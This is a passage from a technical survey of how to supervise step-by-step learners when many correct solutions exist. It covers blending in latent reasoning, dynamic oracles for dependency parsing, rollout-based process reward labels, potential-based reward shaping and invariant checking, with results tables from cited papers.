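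Choosing the target separately at each step can give an invalid solution a loss of zero. Suppose the task is to sort 3, 2, 1 by swapping neighbours, and a learner produces 321, 312, 213, 123. The state 312 is on one recorded path and 213 is on the other, so the loss is zero. But getting from 312 to 213 means swapping the 3 and the 2, which aren't neighbours. Choosing one path for the whole solution gives a loss above zero, because neither path contains both states.

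The version on the right can be too strict. On longer lists, many paths pass through the same state, and a learner can legitimately follow one path to that state and then switch to another. The right-hand version penalises the combined path if the set contains the two original paths but not the combined one. Storing the set as a graph of states and moves avoids both mistakes, because the supervisor can then take the minimum over every route through the graph.

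### Predicting one part at a time

Blending is much less of a problem for a model that predicts its answer in pieces and sees each piece before it predicts the next. Language models write text this way. A model of this kind represents the state at step 2 as

$$P(y_1, y_2, y_3) = P(y_1)\,P(y_2 \mid y_1)\,P(y_3 \mid y_1, y_2).$$

The model can start with a 2 or a 3, each with probability one half. If it starts with 2, it has learned to continue with 3 and then 1, and if it starts with 3, with 1 and then 2, so it never writes 331. The summed loss no longer leads to such errors, because a model reaches its lowest value, 1.39, by giving each correct list a probability of one half and all other lists zero.

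The summed loss still penalises a model for preferring one correct answer over another. A model that writes 231 in 99% of cases and 312 in the rest is always right, but its loss is 4.62. To lower it, the model has to learn every recorded path about equally well, which may waste training if the user needs only one. Nandwani and colleagues mention that step-by-step models can represent such combinations, but they didn't test any. Step-by-step prediction is also slower, which is why many puzzle networks don't use it.

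### Learning a distribution over parents

Kujawa and colleagues instead tried training the network to learn the whole spread of correct solutions. They used two algorithms from the CLRS benchmark, depth-first search and Bellman–Ford, which finds the cheapest route from a starting point to every other point in a graph. Both algorithms output a *parent* for each point, meaning the point just before it on the route.

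For each graph, Kujawa and colleagues ran the algorithm 20 times with random tie-breaking and recorded how often each point was the parent of each other point. Using 50 or 100 runs made little difference. They trained the network to predict this table of frequencies, using a loss that measures the distance between two probability distributions. A sampler then drew parents from the predicted table to build complete solutions. Routes rarely tie when link weights are arbitrary decimals, so the team used only three possible weights for each link in the Bellman–Ford graphs.

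The table below gives the percentage of sampled solutions that were valid, for the sampler that did best on the largest graphs. In the columns marked "true", the sampler drew from the frequencies in the 20 real runs instead of from the network's predictions.

| Points in the graph | Bellman–Ford, true | Bellman–Ford, network | Depth-first, true | Depth-first, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 77 |
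| 16 | 100 | 90 | 18 | 14 |
| 64 | 100 | 54 | 5 | 3 |

For Bellman–Ford, the main limitation is the network, which was trained on graphs of up to 16 nodes and predicts less accurately on larger ones. For depth-first search, even a network that predicted the true frequencies perfectly would fail on large graphs, because samples from those frequencies are nearly always invalid.

The difference comes from whether the choices for separate points can be combined freely. In Bellman–Ford they can, because when two routes to a point tie for shortest, either parent is correct, whatever the parents of the other points are. Choosing the most frequent parent for every point therefore gave a valid solution every time, even at 64 points.

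In depth-first search, one choice restricts the others. For example, if three points, 0, 1 and 2, are all linked to one another, a search from 0 goes either to 1 and then 2, or to 2 and then 1. If each order occurs half the time, the parent of 1 is equally likely to be 0 or 2, and the parent of 2 is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Drawing the two parents independently gives four equally likely results, and two of them are wrong. In one, 0 is the parent of both, although a depth-first search that goes from 0 to 1 must continue to 2 before it backs up. In the other, 1 and 2 are each other's parents, so neither is connected to the start. This is the same problem as in the (0,1) and (1,0) example. Larger graphs have many more of these dependencies, so almost every sample breaks at least one.

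The samplers are designed to follow the structure of a search, so they do better than purely independent draws would. The exact percentages are uncertain. In another measurement in the paper, on graphs of 5 points, the same depth-first sampler was right 90% of the time with the true frequencies and 50% with the network's. It was never right on the larger graphs.

Kujawa and colleagues also tested networks trained the standard way, on one solution per graph, which allows a rough check of whether the extra targets helped. On 64-point graphs, 21% of that network's Bellman–Ford answers were valid, compared with 54% for the network trained on frequencies. Part of that gain may come from the sampler, which uses link weights to pick parents. In depth-first search, the extra targets seem to have hurt. The network trained on one solution produced valid searches for 48% of the 16-point graphs, compared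 with 14% for the network trained on frequencies.

Blending can also inflate scores. If (0,1) and (1,0) are both correct and a grader accepts any cell that agrees with either, (1,1) gets full marks even though it matches neither solution. Kujawa and colleagues therefore counted a solution as correct only if all of it was valid.

### Several written solutions for one hidden path

Models that reason in hidden vectors can have the same problem, because a vector can easily settle between two targets. In *Limits of Continuous Chain-of-Thought in Multi-Step and Multi-Chain Reasoning* (2026), Suleymanzade, Bergmeister and Jegelka tested whether such models learn more from several correct solutions than from one. They compared ordinary written reasoning with two hidden-vector methods, Coconut and CODI. Coconut replaces the written steps with hidden vectors a few at a time, until the model trains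 on the answer alone. CODI trains a student model, which reasons in hidden vectors, alongside a teacher, which reasons in text. It trains the student's hidden state just before the answer to match the teacher's.

The training data were 100,000 grade-school word problems, each with two to five different solutions written by GPT-4.1. In one condition, the model saw the same solution to a problem on every pass through the data. In the other, it saw a randomly chosen one on each pass. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

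| Method | Llama 3.2 (1B), one solution | Llama 3.2 (1B), several | GPT-2, one solution | GPT-2, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 36.2 | 40.3 | 16.5 | 20.0 |
| Coconut | 18.6 | 16.1 | 10.7 | 10.1 |
| CODI | 24.8 | 24.1 | 15.6 | 14.8 |

Written reasoning gained about four points from the extra solutions, which is consistent with the argument about step-by-step prediction. Neither hidden method gained anything. Their losses are mostly under a point and the paper reports no repeated runs, so the evidence that the extra solutions didn't help is stronger than the evidence that they hurt.

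A second test used matrix multiplication, where the order of the steps is easy to control. The product of three matrices, *ABC*, can begin with *AB* or with *BC*. When the training data included both orders, CODI's accuracy on Llama fell from 23.5% to 18.9%. Accuracy with written reasoning changed little, from 97.2% to 95.6%. Coconut's accuracy was near 5% either way, and on GPT-2 both hidden-reasoning methods scored zero.

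Suleymanzade, Bergmeister and Jegelka attribute CODI's failure to averaging. If the teacher's hidden state is $a$ after one solution and $b$ after another, the student minimizes a squared-distance loss by producing $(a+b)/2$, which may not represent any solution. Yerram, He and Choi (2026), in *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models*, write CODI's loss with absolute differences instead of squares. In each coordinate, that loss is the same for every value from $a$ to $b$, so it favors neither the midpoint nor the endpoints.

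This explanation is plausible but untested, and one result in the same paper doesn't fit it. A simpler student, which matches the teacher in the same way but has no hidden steps, improved from 21.8% to 27.7% when the matrix data included both orders. The teacher's states just before the answer may also be similar for different solutions, because they lead to the same answer.

### When a blend is useful

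A blended vector can also be what the task needs. In *Reasoning by Superposition*, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) studied a task in which a model must decide which of two points in a graph can be reached from a starting point. They showed that a small model can keep all the points reached so far in one hidden vector and extend every route at once. Their two-layer model with hidden steps did better than a twelve-layer model that wrote its steps out. Their follow-up, *Emergence of Superposition* (2025), found that this behaviour can develop even if the training data contain only one route per graph.

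The blend works here because each point has its own direction in the vector, so both points remain recognisable when added. The step-2 lists for 3, 2, 1 would also blend safely if each complete list had its own direction. A mixture of 231 and 312 would then mean "one of these two" and would not resemble 331. But if the network represents each position separately, the mixture does not preserve which numbers belong together.

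*Continuous Chain of Thought Enables Parallel Exploration and Reasoning* (Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues, 2025) deliberately trains a model to produce such mixtures. At each step, the model has to match the distribution of symbols across a set of target solutions. The size of the vector limits how many solutions it can hold. It can easily hold the six orders of three numbers, but it doesn't have room for a separate direction for each of the 21 trillion orders of 16 numbers.

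### Sampling a different hidden path each time

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning*, avoid forcing several solutions into one vector. Their model learns to generate a variety of hidden paths and picks one at random for each attempt. The method has four stages:

1. A language model writes several solutions to each training problem, and the researchers keep those with the right answer.
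2. They cut each solution into six pieces and average the word vectors in each piece, which turns the solution into six vectors.
3. A second model learns to turn random noise into sequences of six vectors like these. Different noise gives a different sequence.
4. The original language model, whose weights stay fixed, answers the problem using the generated sequence.

Kim and colleagues measured how often a model found the right answer at least once in 512 attempts and how often it did so in a single attempt. The table shows results for GPT-2, which has about 0.1 billion parameters, averaged over three arithmetic tests and three harder mathematics tests. Each cell gives the percentage for 512 attempts, then for one.

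| Method | Arithmetic | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 63.2 / 36.3 | 40.0 / 4.2 |
| CODI, one solution per problem | 52.3 / 29.0 | 28.4 / 3.8 |
| CODI, several solutions | 52.0 / 27.4 | 37.0 / 3.5 |
| Rationale distribution distillation | 54.7 / 30.3 | 39.8 / 2.7 |

On the harder tests, the new method nearly matches written reasoning over 512 attempts but has the lowest success rate on a single attempt. On arithmetic, its single attempts beat CODI's but not those of the best hidden methods. It solved 40.5% of the grade-school problems on the first attempt, compared with 43.4% for the method from *MUX* in Kim and colleagues' tests. *MUX* (Suleymanzade, Gozeten and colleagues, 2026) trains each hidden vector on its own stretch of a written solution.

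The larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, showed a wider gap on the same problems. Over 512 attempts, the new method reached 87.6% and CODI 84.8%. On single attempts, the new method reached 21.2%, CODI 27.4%, and written reasoning 55.3%.

Success over 512 attempts is valuable if something, such as a proof checker or a program's tests, can identify the right answer. Without such a check, the user has hundreds of candidates and no good way to choose. A model can also raise its success rate over 512 attempts by guessing more widely.

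Choosing a path at random seems to account for little of the improvement. When Kim and colleagues generated one hidden path per problem and reused it for all 512 attempts, the success rate fell only from 54.7% to 54.0% on arithmetic and from 39.8% to 38.5% on the harder tests. CODI gained 8.6 points on the harder tests from training on several solutions, most of the 11.4-point difference between ordinary CODI and the new method. So extra solutions can help a model with a single hidden path cover more answers, even though its single attempts get slightly worse. This fits the earlier finding that extra solutions don't improve its accuracy.

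Kim and colleagues also deliberately add training targets that lie between the vectors of two correct solutions to the same problem. This raised success over 512 attempts by 2.1 points on arithmetic and 3.6 on the harder tests. To check that such blends make sense, they took pairs of correct solutions with the same number of steps and words per step and gave the language model the exact midpoint. It answered correctly 99.99% of the time, but only 44% of the time when one of the two solutions came from a different problem. Closely matched solutions to a word problem probably contain nearly the same calculations, so their average is still readable, whereas the average of 231 and 312 is not an ordering of 1, 2 and 3.

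All these hidden-reasoning experiments used small models and short solutions. Yerram and colleagues tested hidden-reasoning methods on models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters with more realistic solutions, about 350 tokens (words or parts of words) long instead of 25. The best method was only about 40% as accurate as written reasoning.

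## Judging a state by whether a correct result is still reachable

A supervisor can judge a state by whether the learner can still reach a correct result from it, instead of comparing it with recorded states. Every state on a valid path passes this test, because the rest of the path leads to a correct result. If the supervisor can apply the test without error, it gives no false penalties, and nobody has to collect alternative solutions.

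In the sorting problem, 231 and 312 both pass, while 331 fails because no swap can bring back the 2. If swaps are unlimited, every order of the three numbers passes, so the test can't detect a learner that makes no progress. With a limit of three swaps, 231 and 312 still pass after the first swap, because each is two swaps from the sorted order. A learner that then goes back to 321 fails, because it needs three more swaps and has only one left.

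For most problems nobody can compute the exact answer, because it depends on every possible continuation. Parsing is an exception.

### Static and dynamic oracles

A parser like the one in the earlier "dogs chase cats" example links each word to the word it depends on, and several sequences of actions can build the same tree. During training, a program called an *oracle* uses the correct tree to choose the parser's next action. A *static oracle* prescribes one sequence of actions per tree, which amounts to a reference trajectory. Cohen and colleagues changed the parser's rules so that only one sequence could build each tree. *A Dynamic Oracle for Arc-Eager Dependency Parsing* (Goldberg and Nivre, 2012) keeps the rules and instead introduces a *dynamic oracle*, which accepts every action after which the parser can still get as many links right as it could before.

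Their parser takes words from a queue and keeps unfinished ones on a stack. It has four actions:

- Shift moves the next word from the queue to the stack.
- Left-link makes the top word of the stack depend on the next word in the queue, and removes it from the stack.
- Right-link makes the next word in the queue depend on the top word of the stack, and moves it onto the stack.
- Reduce removes the top word of the stack, provided that it already depends on something.

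Let $L(G)$ be the number of correct links missing from a finished tree $G$. The cost of action $a$ in state $c$ is

$$\text{cost}(a, c) = \min_{G \text{ reachable after } a} L(G) \;-\; \min_{G \text{ reachable from } c} L(G).$$

The dynamic oracle accepts every action with a cost of zero. At least one such action always exists, because some action must lead towards the best tree still reachable.

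### "He wrote her a letter."

In the correct tree for this sentence, "he", "her", "letter" and the full stop all depend on "wrote", and "a" depends on "letter". After four correct actions, the top of the stack is "wrote, her" and the queue is "a letter ." The parser has finished with "her" and must remove it before linking "letter" to "wrote". It can remove "her" now, or shift "a" first and remove "her" later. Both orders give the correct tree, but the usual static oracle always shifts first, so it wrongly penalizes a parser that removes "her" first.

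Now suppose that the parser had made a mistake one action earlier and shifted "her" without linking it to "wrote". The parser can link only a stack word with a queue word, and both words are now on the stack, so it has lost that link for good. Reduce can't remove "her" either, because "her" doesn't depend on anything. The parser then shifts "a" and links it to "letter", which leaves "wrote, her" on the stack and "letter ." in the queue. It has three options:

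| Action | Consequence | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shift "letter" | "letter" can no longer depend on "wrote" | 1 |
| Right-link: "letter" depends on "her" | "letter" can no longer depend on "wrote" | 1 |
| Left-link: "her" depends on "letter" | The link is wrong, but "her" leaves the stack | 0 |

The static oracle shifts "letter" and then the full stop, and the finished tree lacks three correct links. The dynamic oracle chooses the wrong link in the last row. This makes no other correct link unreachable, since "her" has already lost its correct link, and the finished tree lacks only that one.

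### What the parsers gained

With a dynamic oracle, the parser can use any correct order during training and practise recovering from its own mistakes. Goldberg and Nivre tested these two changes one after the other. In the second test, the parser followed its own choice, right or wrong, 90% of the time from the third pass through the data onwards. The table shows their average scores, measured as the percentage of words with both the right link and the right grammatical label.

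| Training | 11 English collections | 10 languages |
|---|---|---|
| One prescribed sequence | 78.62 | 74.33 |
| Any action with zero cost | 78.85 | 74.42 |
| The same, with practice after mistakes | 79.71 | 75.84 |

Accepting every correct order raised the score by only 0.1 to 0.2 points, so penalizing some correct orders had evidently done this parser little harm. Most of the improvement came from training the parser on what to do after a mistake. A static oracle can't supervise that training because its rules are reliable only on its own path. Scores for Hungarian and Turkish barely improved with either change.

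In *Hybrid Oracle*, Ren and Sun (2017) found a larger benefit from accepting every correct order, without any practice after mistakes. They used a neural parser for Chinese and a different set of actions, arc-standard, in which a word with dependents on both sides can often take either side first. In one of their two collections, 93% of the training sentences had more than one correct sequence. Accepting them all raised the score from 83.4 to 83.9 in that collection and from 79.3 to 80.2 in the other. Fewer false penalties may not explain the whole gain, because the parser also followed a randomly chosen correct sequence on each pass, which works a little like extra training data.

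The benefit of practising after mistakes has held up better. Goldberg and Nivre (2013), in *Training Deterministic Parsers with Non-Deterministic Oracles*, repeated the experiment with three sets of actions, ten languages and five runs of each. The average gains for the three sets were 1.3, 0.8 and 0.5 points. The 0.5 gain comes from practice alone, because that parser's ordinary training already accepted every correct order. Ballesteros, Goldberg and colleagues (2016), in *Training with Exploration Improves a Greedy Stack LSTM Parser*, raised a neural parser's English score from 89.8 to 90.4. Because the network became accurate early in training and its first choice rarely led to a mistake, they had it sample actions from its own probabilities. Giving unlikely actions more weight brought the score to 90.6.

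### When the exact answer is cheap

The definition of cost involves every tree the parser could still build, and there are too many to list. Goldberg and Nivre avoid listing them by using a property they call *arc decomposition*. A set of actions has this property if, whenever the parser can still make each of several compatible links separately, it can also make all of them together. The cost of an action is then the number of correct links it makes impossible, which a program can count quickly.

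They proved that three common sets of actions have this property, including the one in the letter example. Arc-standard does not. Suppose its stack is *a*, *b*, *c*, and in the correct tree *a* depends on *b* and *b* depends on *c*. Arc-standard links the top two words of the stack and removes the dependent one. If the parser links *b* to *c* first, it removes *b*, and *a* can no longer depend on it. To link *a* to *b* first, it must remove *c* by making *c* depend on *b*, which reverses the correct link. The parser can therefore make either correct link, but not both. Depth-first search caused the same problem in the previous section.

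*A tabular method for dynamic oracles in transition-based parsing* (Goldberg, Sartorio and Satta, 2014) gives an exact oracle for arc-standard, but it is much slower. Ballesteros and colleagues switched to a similar set of actions because they expected the arc-standard oracle to make training take several times longer. Parsers that group words into phrases can also have fast oracles. *Span-Based Constituency Parsing with a Structure-Label System and Provably Optimal Dynamic Oracles* (Cross and Huang, 2016) presents one whose average time per action doesn't grow with sentence length. *Discontinuous Constituency Parsing with a Stack-Free Transition System and a Dynamic Oracle* (Coavoux and Cohen, 2019) extends it to phrases with gaps. Coavoux and Cohen's parser can build a three-word phrase in three different orders, and the oracle accepts all three.

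Each of these oracles needed its own design and proof. *Policy Gradient as a Proxy for Dynamic Oracles in Constituency Parsing* (Fried and Klein, 2018) tested a substitute that needs neither. The parser samples several complete trees for a sentence, and training favours the actions in the trees that score well. This did better than training on one prescribed sequence in 14 of 15 comparisons. Where a dynamic oracle was available, the best method using it did better than sampling in 10 of 12 comparisons. At least in parsing, sampling is therefore a workable replacement for a dynamic oracle, but usually a weaker one.

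### Estimating reachability with rollouts

No exact test of reachability exists for written mathematics, so researchers estimate it by sampling. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. A language model, called the completer, writes $N$ continuations from the step, called *rollouts*, and software compares their final answers with the known one. If $K$ of the rollouts reach the correct answer, the *soft label* is $K/N$. The *hard label* is 1 if at least one rollout reaches it and 0 otherwise.

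Take the earlier problem about a fraction equal to 2/5, whose numerator is 14. Suppose that a completer writes 8 rollouts from each of these lines, with invented results:

| Line in the solution | Correct? | Rollouts that reach 14 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5*x* = 2(3*x* − 7) | Yes | 6 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 5*k* = 6*k* − 7, where the numerator is 2*k* | Yes | 5 | 0.625 | 1 |
| 5*x* = 6*x* − 7 | No | 1 | 0.125 | 1 |
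| 2/5 = 4/10 = 6/15 = … | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two lines come from different methods and both pass, although the second appears nowhere in the sample solution. The third line has an algebra mistake, and most rollouts continue from it to *x* = 7. One of them checks that answer, finds that 7/14 isn't 2/5, and starts again, so the hard label marks the mistake as correct. The last line begins a list of equal fractions that would reach the answer at 14/35, but this completer never gets that far, so the student receives a false penalty.

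Even with these errors, rollout labels are useful. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on hard labels from 8 rollouts per step and used it to train a language model with 7 billion parameters. The language model's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on grade-school problems and from 28.6% to 33.0% on the harder MATH problems. With a reward model trained on final answers, it reached 81.8% and 31.3%.

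### How much 8 rollouts can show

If a rollout from some step succeeds with probability $p$, all $N$ rollouts fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. For a correct step on a hard problem with $p = 0.1$, all 8 rollouts fail 43% of the time. The hard label is then a false penalty. With 64 rollouts, this happens about once in 800 tries.

More rollouts also make the hard label more likely to approve a wrong step. If the completer recovers from a wrong step 5% of the time, the hard label approves that step with probability 34% after 8 rollouts and 96% after 64. Soft labels don't have this problem, since more rollouts bring the fraction closer to $p$. But with only 8 rollouts, the fraction typically misses by about 0.18 when $p$ is 0.5.

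Recent work tries to account for this uncertainty. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) recommends training on the count, such as 6 successes in 8 attempts, because a model trained to output exactly 0.75 may learn the sampling noise. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that among steps with a hard label of 1, those with the fewest successful rollouts are the least reliable. The third line of the example is such a step.

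### Weak solvers and strong solvers

Other errors remain no matter how many rollouts the supervisor samples, because $p$ depends on the solver as well as on the step. A weak solver fails even from good states, and a strong solver recovers after mistakes. The parsers above can't undo a link, so a mistake permanently lowers the best result they can reach, but a language model can write "wait, that's wrong" and start again. A strong enough model can reach a correct answer from nearly any text, so the labels contain almost no information about the steps.

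Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, measured the combined effect by comparing hard labels with human step labels. Across seven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the two agreed on 61% to 67% of steps, where random labels would agree on 50%. Larger models did no better. The largest reached 63% and the smallest two about 66%, but unlike the largest, those two specialise in mathematics. All seven agreement rates are well below the 76% that Rizvi and colleagues measured for rollouts on a small sample of MATH problems.

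Xie and colleagues then tried to clean up the labels. A second language model read each successful rollout and discounted those that explicitly corrected the step being labeled. With the better of the two models tried as judges, this raised agreement with the human labels to between 67% and 71%. Next they trained a reward model on the cleaned labels, replaced the labels that strongly conflicted with its predictions, and trained it again. The table shows percentages on ProcessBench, the error-finding test used in the comparison with SPARE, for reward models with the same base model and training solutions.

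| Training labels | Correct MATH solutions passed | First errors found, MATH | Correct olympiad solutions passed | First errors found, olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rollouts | 77.8 | 21.5 | 60.1 | 12.6 |
| Self-corrected rollouts discounted | 78.5 | 41.9 | 61.2 | 22.5 |
| The same, with doubtful labels replaced | 79.8 | 55.2 | 60.5 | 35.8 |

The cleaning more than doubled the share of errors found but barely changed the share of correct solutions passed. Even the best version wrongly flags about two in five correct solutions to olympiad problems. The cleaning therefore works mainly on bad steps that had been approved. Xie and colleagues suggest that false penalties are harder to remove because a rollout that recovers from a mistake usually mentions the mistake, whereas a rollout that fails from a good step contains no sign that the step was good.

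Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Save the Good Prefix* that 88% of 3,000 wrong solutions began with at least one correct step, and that the first error came on average about a third of the way through. They also gave a model 32 attempts at each of 30 competition problems. All 32 attempts failed on 8 of the problems, but the model solved them when it continued from the correct beginning of one of its own failed attempts. Zero successes in 32 attempts is therefore poor evidence that no correct result is reachable. Some of the later successes may come from trying more often, since 32 continuations from each of up to 32 beginnings allow up to 1,024 extra attempts per problem.

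Because rollouts depend on the solver, they penalise an unfamiliar method when the completer can't finish it, much as a collected set penalises a method that nobody recorded. Rollouts are probably less restrictive, since a model can often complete an argument that it would not have started. But when an older model labels a newer model's work, false penalties are likely to be most common where the newer model has learned something the older one hasn't.

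### The cost of rollouts

Xie and colleagues labelled about a million steps from 128,000 solutions with 8 rollouts each, or roughly 8 million continuations. Rollouts from early steps are nearly as long as a full solution, and those from late steps are short. For a solution with $T$ steps, 8 rollouts from every step but the last contain about $4T(T-1)$ steps in total, or as much text as $4(T-1)$ complete solutions. Labelling a solution of eight steps, about the average in their data, therefore requires generating as much text as 28 new solutions, and labelling one of 100 steps requires as much as 396.

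The supervisor also needs the correct answer, or a program that can recognise one. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, give both requirements as reasons to look for other ways of labelling steps. Their method uses the probabilities that a language model assigns, after each step, to a plus sign meaning "correct" and a minus sign meaning "incorrect".

### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

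Rollouts and references can also supply small rewards during training, in addition to the reward for the final result. These rewards can change which solutions are best, as when a learner could get a perfect matching score by staying at 321 forever. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one form of extra reward avoids this. The designer gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and pays only for changes in it:

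$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount, the factor by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. Without discounting, $\gamma$ is 1 and the extra rewards over a whole path add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_1).$$

The potential of every intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. With discounting, the same cancellation leaves $\gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_1)$. If the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, only $-\Phi(s_1)$ remains. All attempts at a problem have the same first state, so their totals change by the same amount and the best policies do not change.

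For 3, 2, 1, let the potential be the progress along the reference path: 1 for 231, 2 for 213, and 0 for everything else.

| Swap | Reference path | Extra reward | Other path | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 321 to 231 | +1 | 321 to 312 | 0 |
| Second | 231 to 213 | +1 | 312 to 132 | 0 |
| Third | 213 to 123 | −2 | 132 to 123 | 0 |
| Total | | 0 | | 0 |

Using the potential itself as the reward at each state would have given the reference path 3 and the other path 0. Swapping the 3 and the 2 back and forth also gives no net reward under the difference rule, because each +1 is followed by a −1.

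The theorem establishes which policies are best, but not which of them a learner will find in limited training. In the table, a move to 231 earns a reward immediately, while the −2 that cancels it comes two swaps later. A learner that judges a move mainly by the rewards that soon follow will try the reference path first. If that path works, the learner may rarely try the other one, even on a problem where the other path is shorter. Stopping an attempt early also prevents the cancellation. After two swaps, the reference path is ahead by 2 unless the designer subtracts the remaining potential. A method that compares only the total rewards of complete attempts gets no guidance from the potential, since every total changes by the same amount.

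A potential based on reachability has less of this bias than one based on a reference. Goldberg and Nivre's cost already has the right form, because it is the change in the smallest number of missing links still possible. In the letter example, the first mistake and the two later shifts each have a cost of 1, which adds up to the 3 links missing from the finished tree. For written mathematics, the natural potential is the chance of success. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes a reward in which one part depends on how much a step improves a second model's chance of reaching the answer. If that chance goes from 0.5 to 0.75 to 1, this part of the reward is 0.25 for each step. A method that the second model handles poorly gets less reward at first.

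Some designers accept a changed goal to get faster learning. Liu and colleagues give failed attempts a bonus for the correct steps before the first error. This can favour an approach that succeeds less often. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and the bonus is 0.8. An approach that succeeds half the time and otherwise gets the bonus averages 0.9, while one that succeeds 85% of the time and otherwise fails at the first step averages only 0.85. However, the bonus gives the learner some signal on problems where every attempt fails. For a simplified problem with $H$ steps and few correct paths, Liu and colleagues prove that training on results alone needs at least about $2^H/H$ attempts, while training with the bonus needs at most about $H$. With 20 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, these bounds are about 52,000 and 20 attempts.

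### Reachable results and unsound steps

An overseer often needs to know whether the steps are right, and a high chance of success is weak evidence of that. Gadetsky and colleagues point out that the literature uses "process reward model" both for models that estimate the chance of a correct final answer and for models that judge whether a step is correct. The two can disagree when a solver recovers from a wrong step. In the face-mask problem, a solver can continue from the false statement "there are 2 days in a day" and still reach the correct answer, 12.

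The difference matters most when people can't check the result. Rollouts work for competition mathematics because somebody already knows the answer. If the question is whether a new AI system is safe, as in the case Bowkis and colleagues consider, nobody can count how many continuations end in the right verdict. Even if the right verdict were known, an argument built on fabricated evidence could lead to it as easily as an honest one.

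Knowing exactly which results are still reachable doesn't remove this limit. After the parser's mistake in "He wrote her a letter", the only action that made the final result no worse was to make "her" depend on "letter". The dynamic oracle accepts that action for this reason, even though the dependency is wrong.

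## Checking invariants instead of matching states

The dynamic oracle accepts a wrong link when that link does not make the result any worse. A supervisor who wants the steps themselves to be right can write down rules that all correct work follows and check each attempt against them. This requires neither a recorded solution nor an estimate of what the learner could still achieve.

### Three checks for 3, 2, 1

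For sorting by neighbour swaps, three rules are enough:

- A state property: every list contains the same numbers as the input.
- A step rule: every step swaps two neighbours.
- A progress measure: every step lowers the number of out-of-order pairs by one.

| Step | Reference | Out-of-order pairs | Another path | Out-of-order pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 321 | 3 | 321 | 3 |
| 2 | 231 | 2 | 312 | 2 |
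| 3 | 213 | 1 | 132 | 1 |
| 4 | 123 | 0 | 123 | 0 |

Both paths pass, although the rules mention neither. The supervisor doesn't need an answer key either, because once the count of out-of-order pairs reaches zero, the list has the right numbers in ascending order, so it must be 123.

Checking the rules also catches faulty work that scored well under reference matching. The corrupt list 331 scored higher than the valid 312 when a supervisor counted matching cells, but it fails the state property because the 2 is missing. The path 321, 312, 213, 123 had zero loss when the supervisor chose the closest target separately at each step. Its lists all contain the right numbers and its count falls from 3 to 0 as it should, but the move from 312 to 213 breaks the step rule. A learner that swaps the 3 and the 2 back and forth satisfies the state property and the step rule, and fails only the progress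 measure.

The rules don't get longer as the problem grows. Reversing a list of 16 numbers takes 120 swaps of adjacent numbers, so the supervisor checks 120 steps. The same rules accept every shortest path, and the number of such paths has 96 digits.

In this form, the progress measure rejects harmless detours, such as the path 321, 231, 321, 312, 132, 123, which has counts of 3, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0. A designer who wants to allow this path could instead require a new lowest count at least once in every three swaps. A list that starts with three out-of-order pairs would then allow at most nine swaps, so the learner still couldn't go on forever. Selection sort needs a different change, since its single move from 321 to 123 exchanges numbers that aren't neighbours. The step rule could allow the learner to exchange any two numbers that are out of order, and the progress measure could require the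 count to fall by at least one.

A rule that a path either passes or fails is easy to use as a label or a reward, but harder to use as a training loss, which the network must be able to lower gradually. The regulariser that Rodionov and Prokhorenkova applied to sorting comes close to a gradual version, because it encourages a property that all comparison sorts share.

### Why the rules cover paths nobody listed

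Lamport and Merz (2020), in *Prophecy Made Simple*, describe a system with two formulas. *Init* describes the states in which the system can start, and *Next* describes the pairs of successive states that it permits. To prove that a property *Inv* holds in every state the system can reach, it is enough to show that

$$\textit{Init} \Rightarrow \textit{Inv} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \textit{Inv} \wedge \textit{Next} \Rightarrow \textit{Inv}'.$$

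Here $\textit{Inv}'$ is the same property applied to the state after the step. A property that meets both conditions is an *inductive invariant*. In sorting, the input is a rearrangement of itself, and swapping two neighbours in a rearrangement gives another rearrangement. By induction, every later list is a rearrangement of the input, no matter how many swaps the learner makes or in what order.

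Some properties hold in every reachable state but don't meet the second condition. For example, "the list is not 331" stays true throughout any sort of 3, 2, 1 by neighbour swaps. But the property also allows 313, which one swap turns into 331, so the proof fails because of a list that never occurs. The proof works if we instead prove a stronger property that also rules out 313, here that 1, 2 and 3 each appear exactly once.

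The induction also means that a supervisor who can check the start and every step doesn't need to check the state property. The property becomes useful when some steps are missing from the record. For example, someone who bubble sorts 321 and writes down the starting list and the result of each pass records 321, 213, 123. The supervisor can't apply the step rule to the jump from 321 to 213, which took two swaps, but can still check that every recorded list contains the right numbers.

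Lamport and Merz treat a specification as a test that any sequence of states passes or fails, and they warn against thinking of it as a recipe for generating sequences. When several pairs are out of order, a sorting program has to pick one to swap, but the specification can leave that choice open and accept a set of paths. A supervisor using the specification checks whether the learner's path is in that set, whereas reference matching checks whether it matches a single reference path.

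The same theory explains why a progress measure is needed. *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (Abadi and Lamport, 1988) distinguishes *safety* properties, which require that something bad never happens, from *liveness* properties, which require that something good eventually happens. A finite record can show that a learner has broken a safety property, for example by making an illegal swap, but it cannot show that the learner has broken the requirement to sort the list eventually, because a learner that has wasted a million swaps might still finish. A progress measure replaces "eventually" with a requirement whose violation a finite record can show.

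### Different notation and different step sizes

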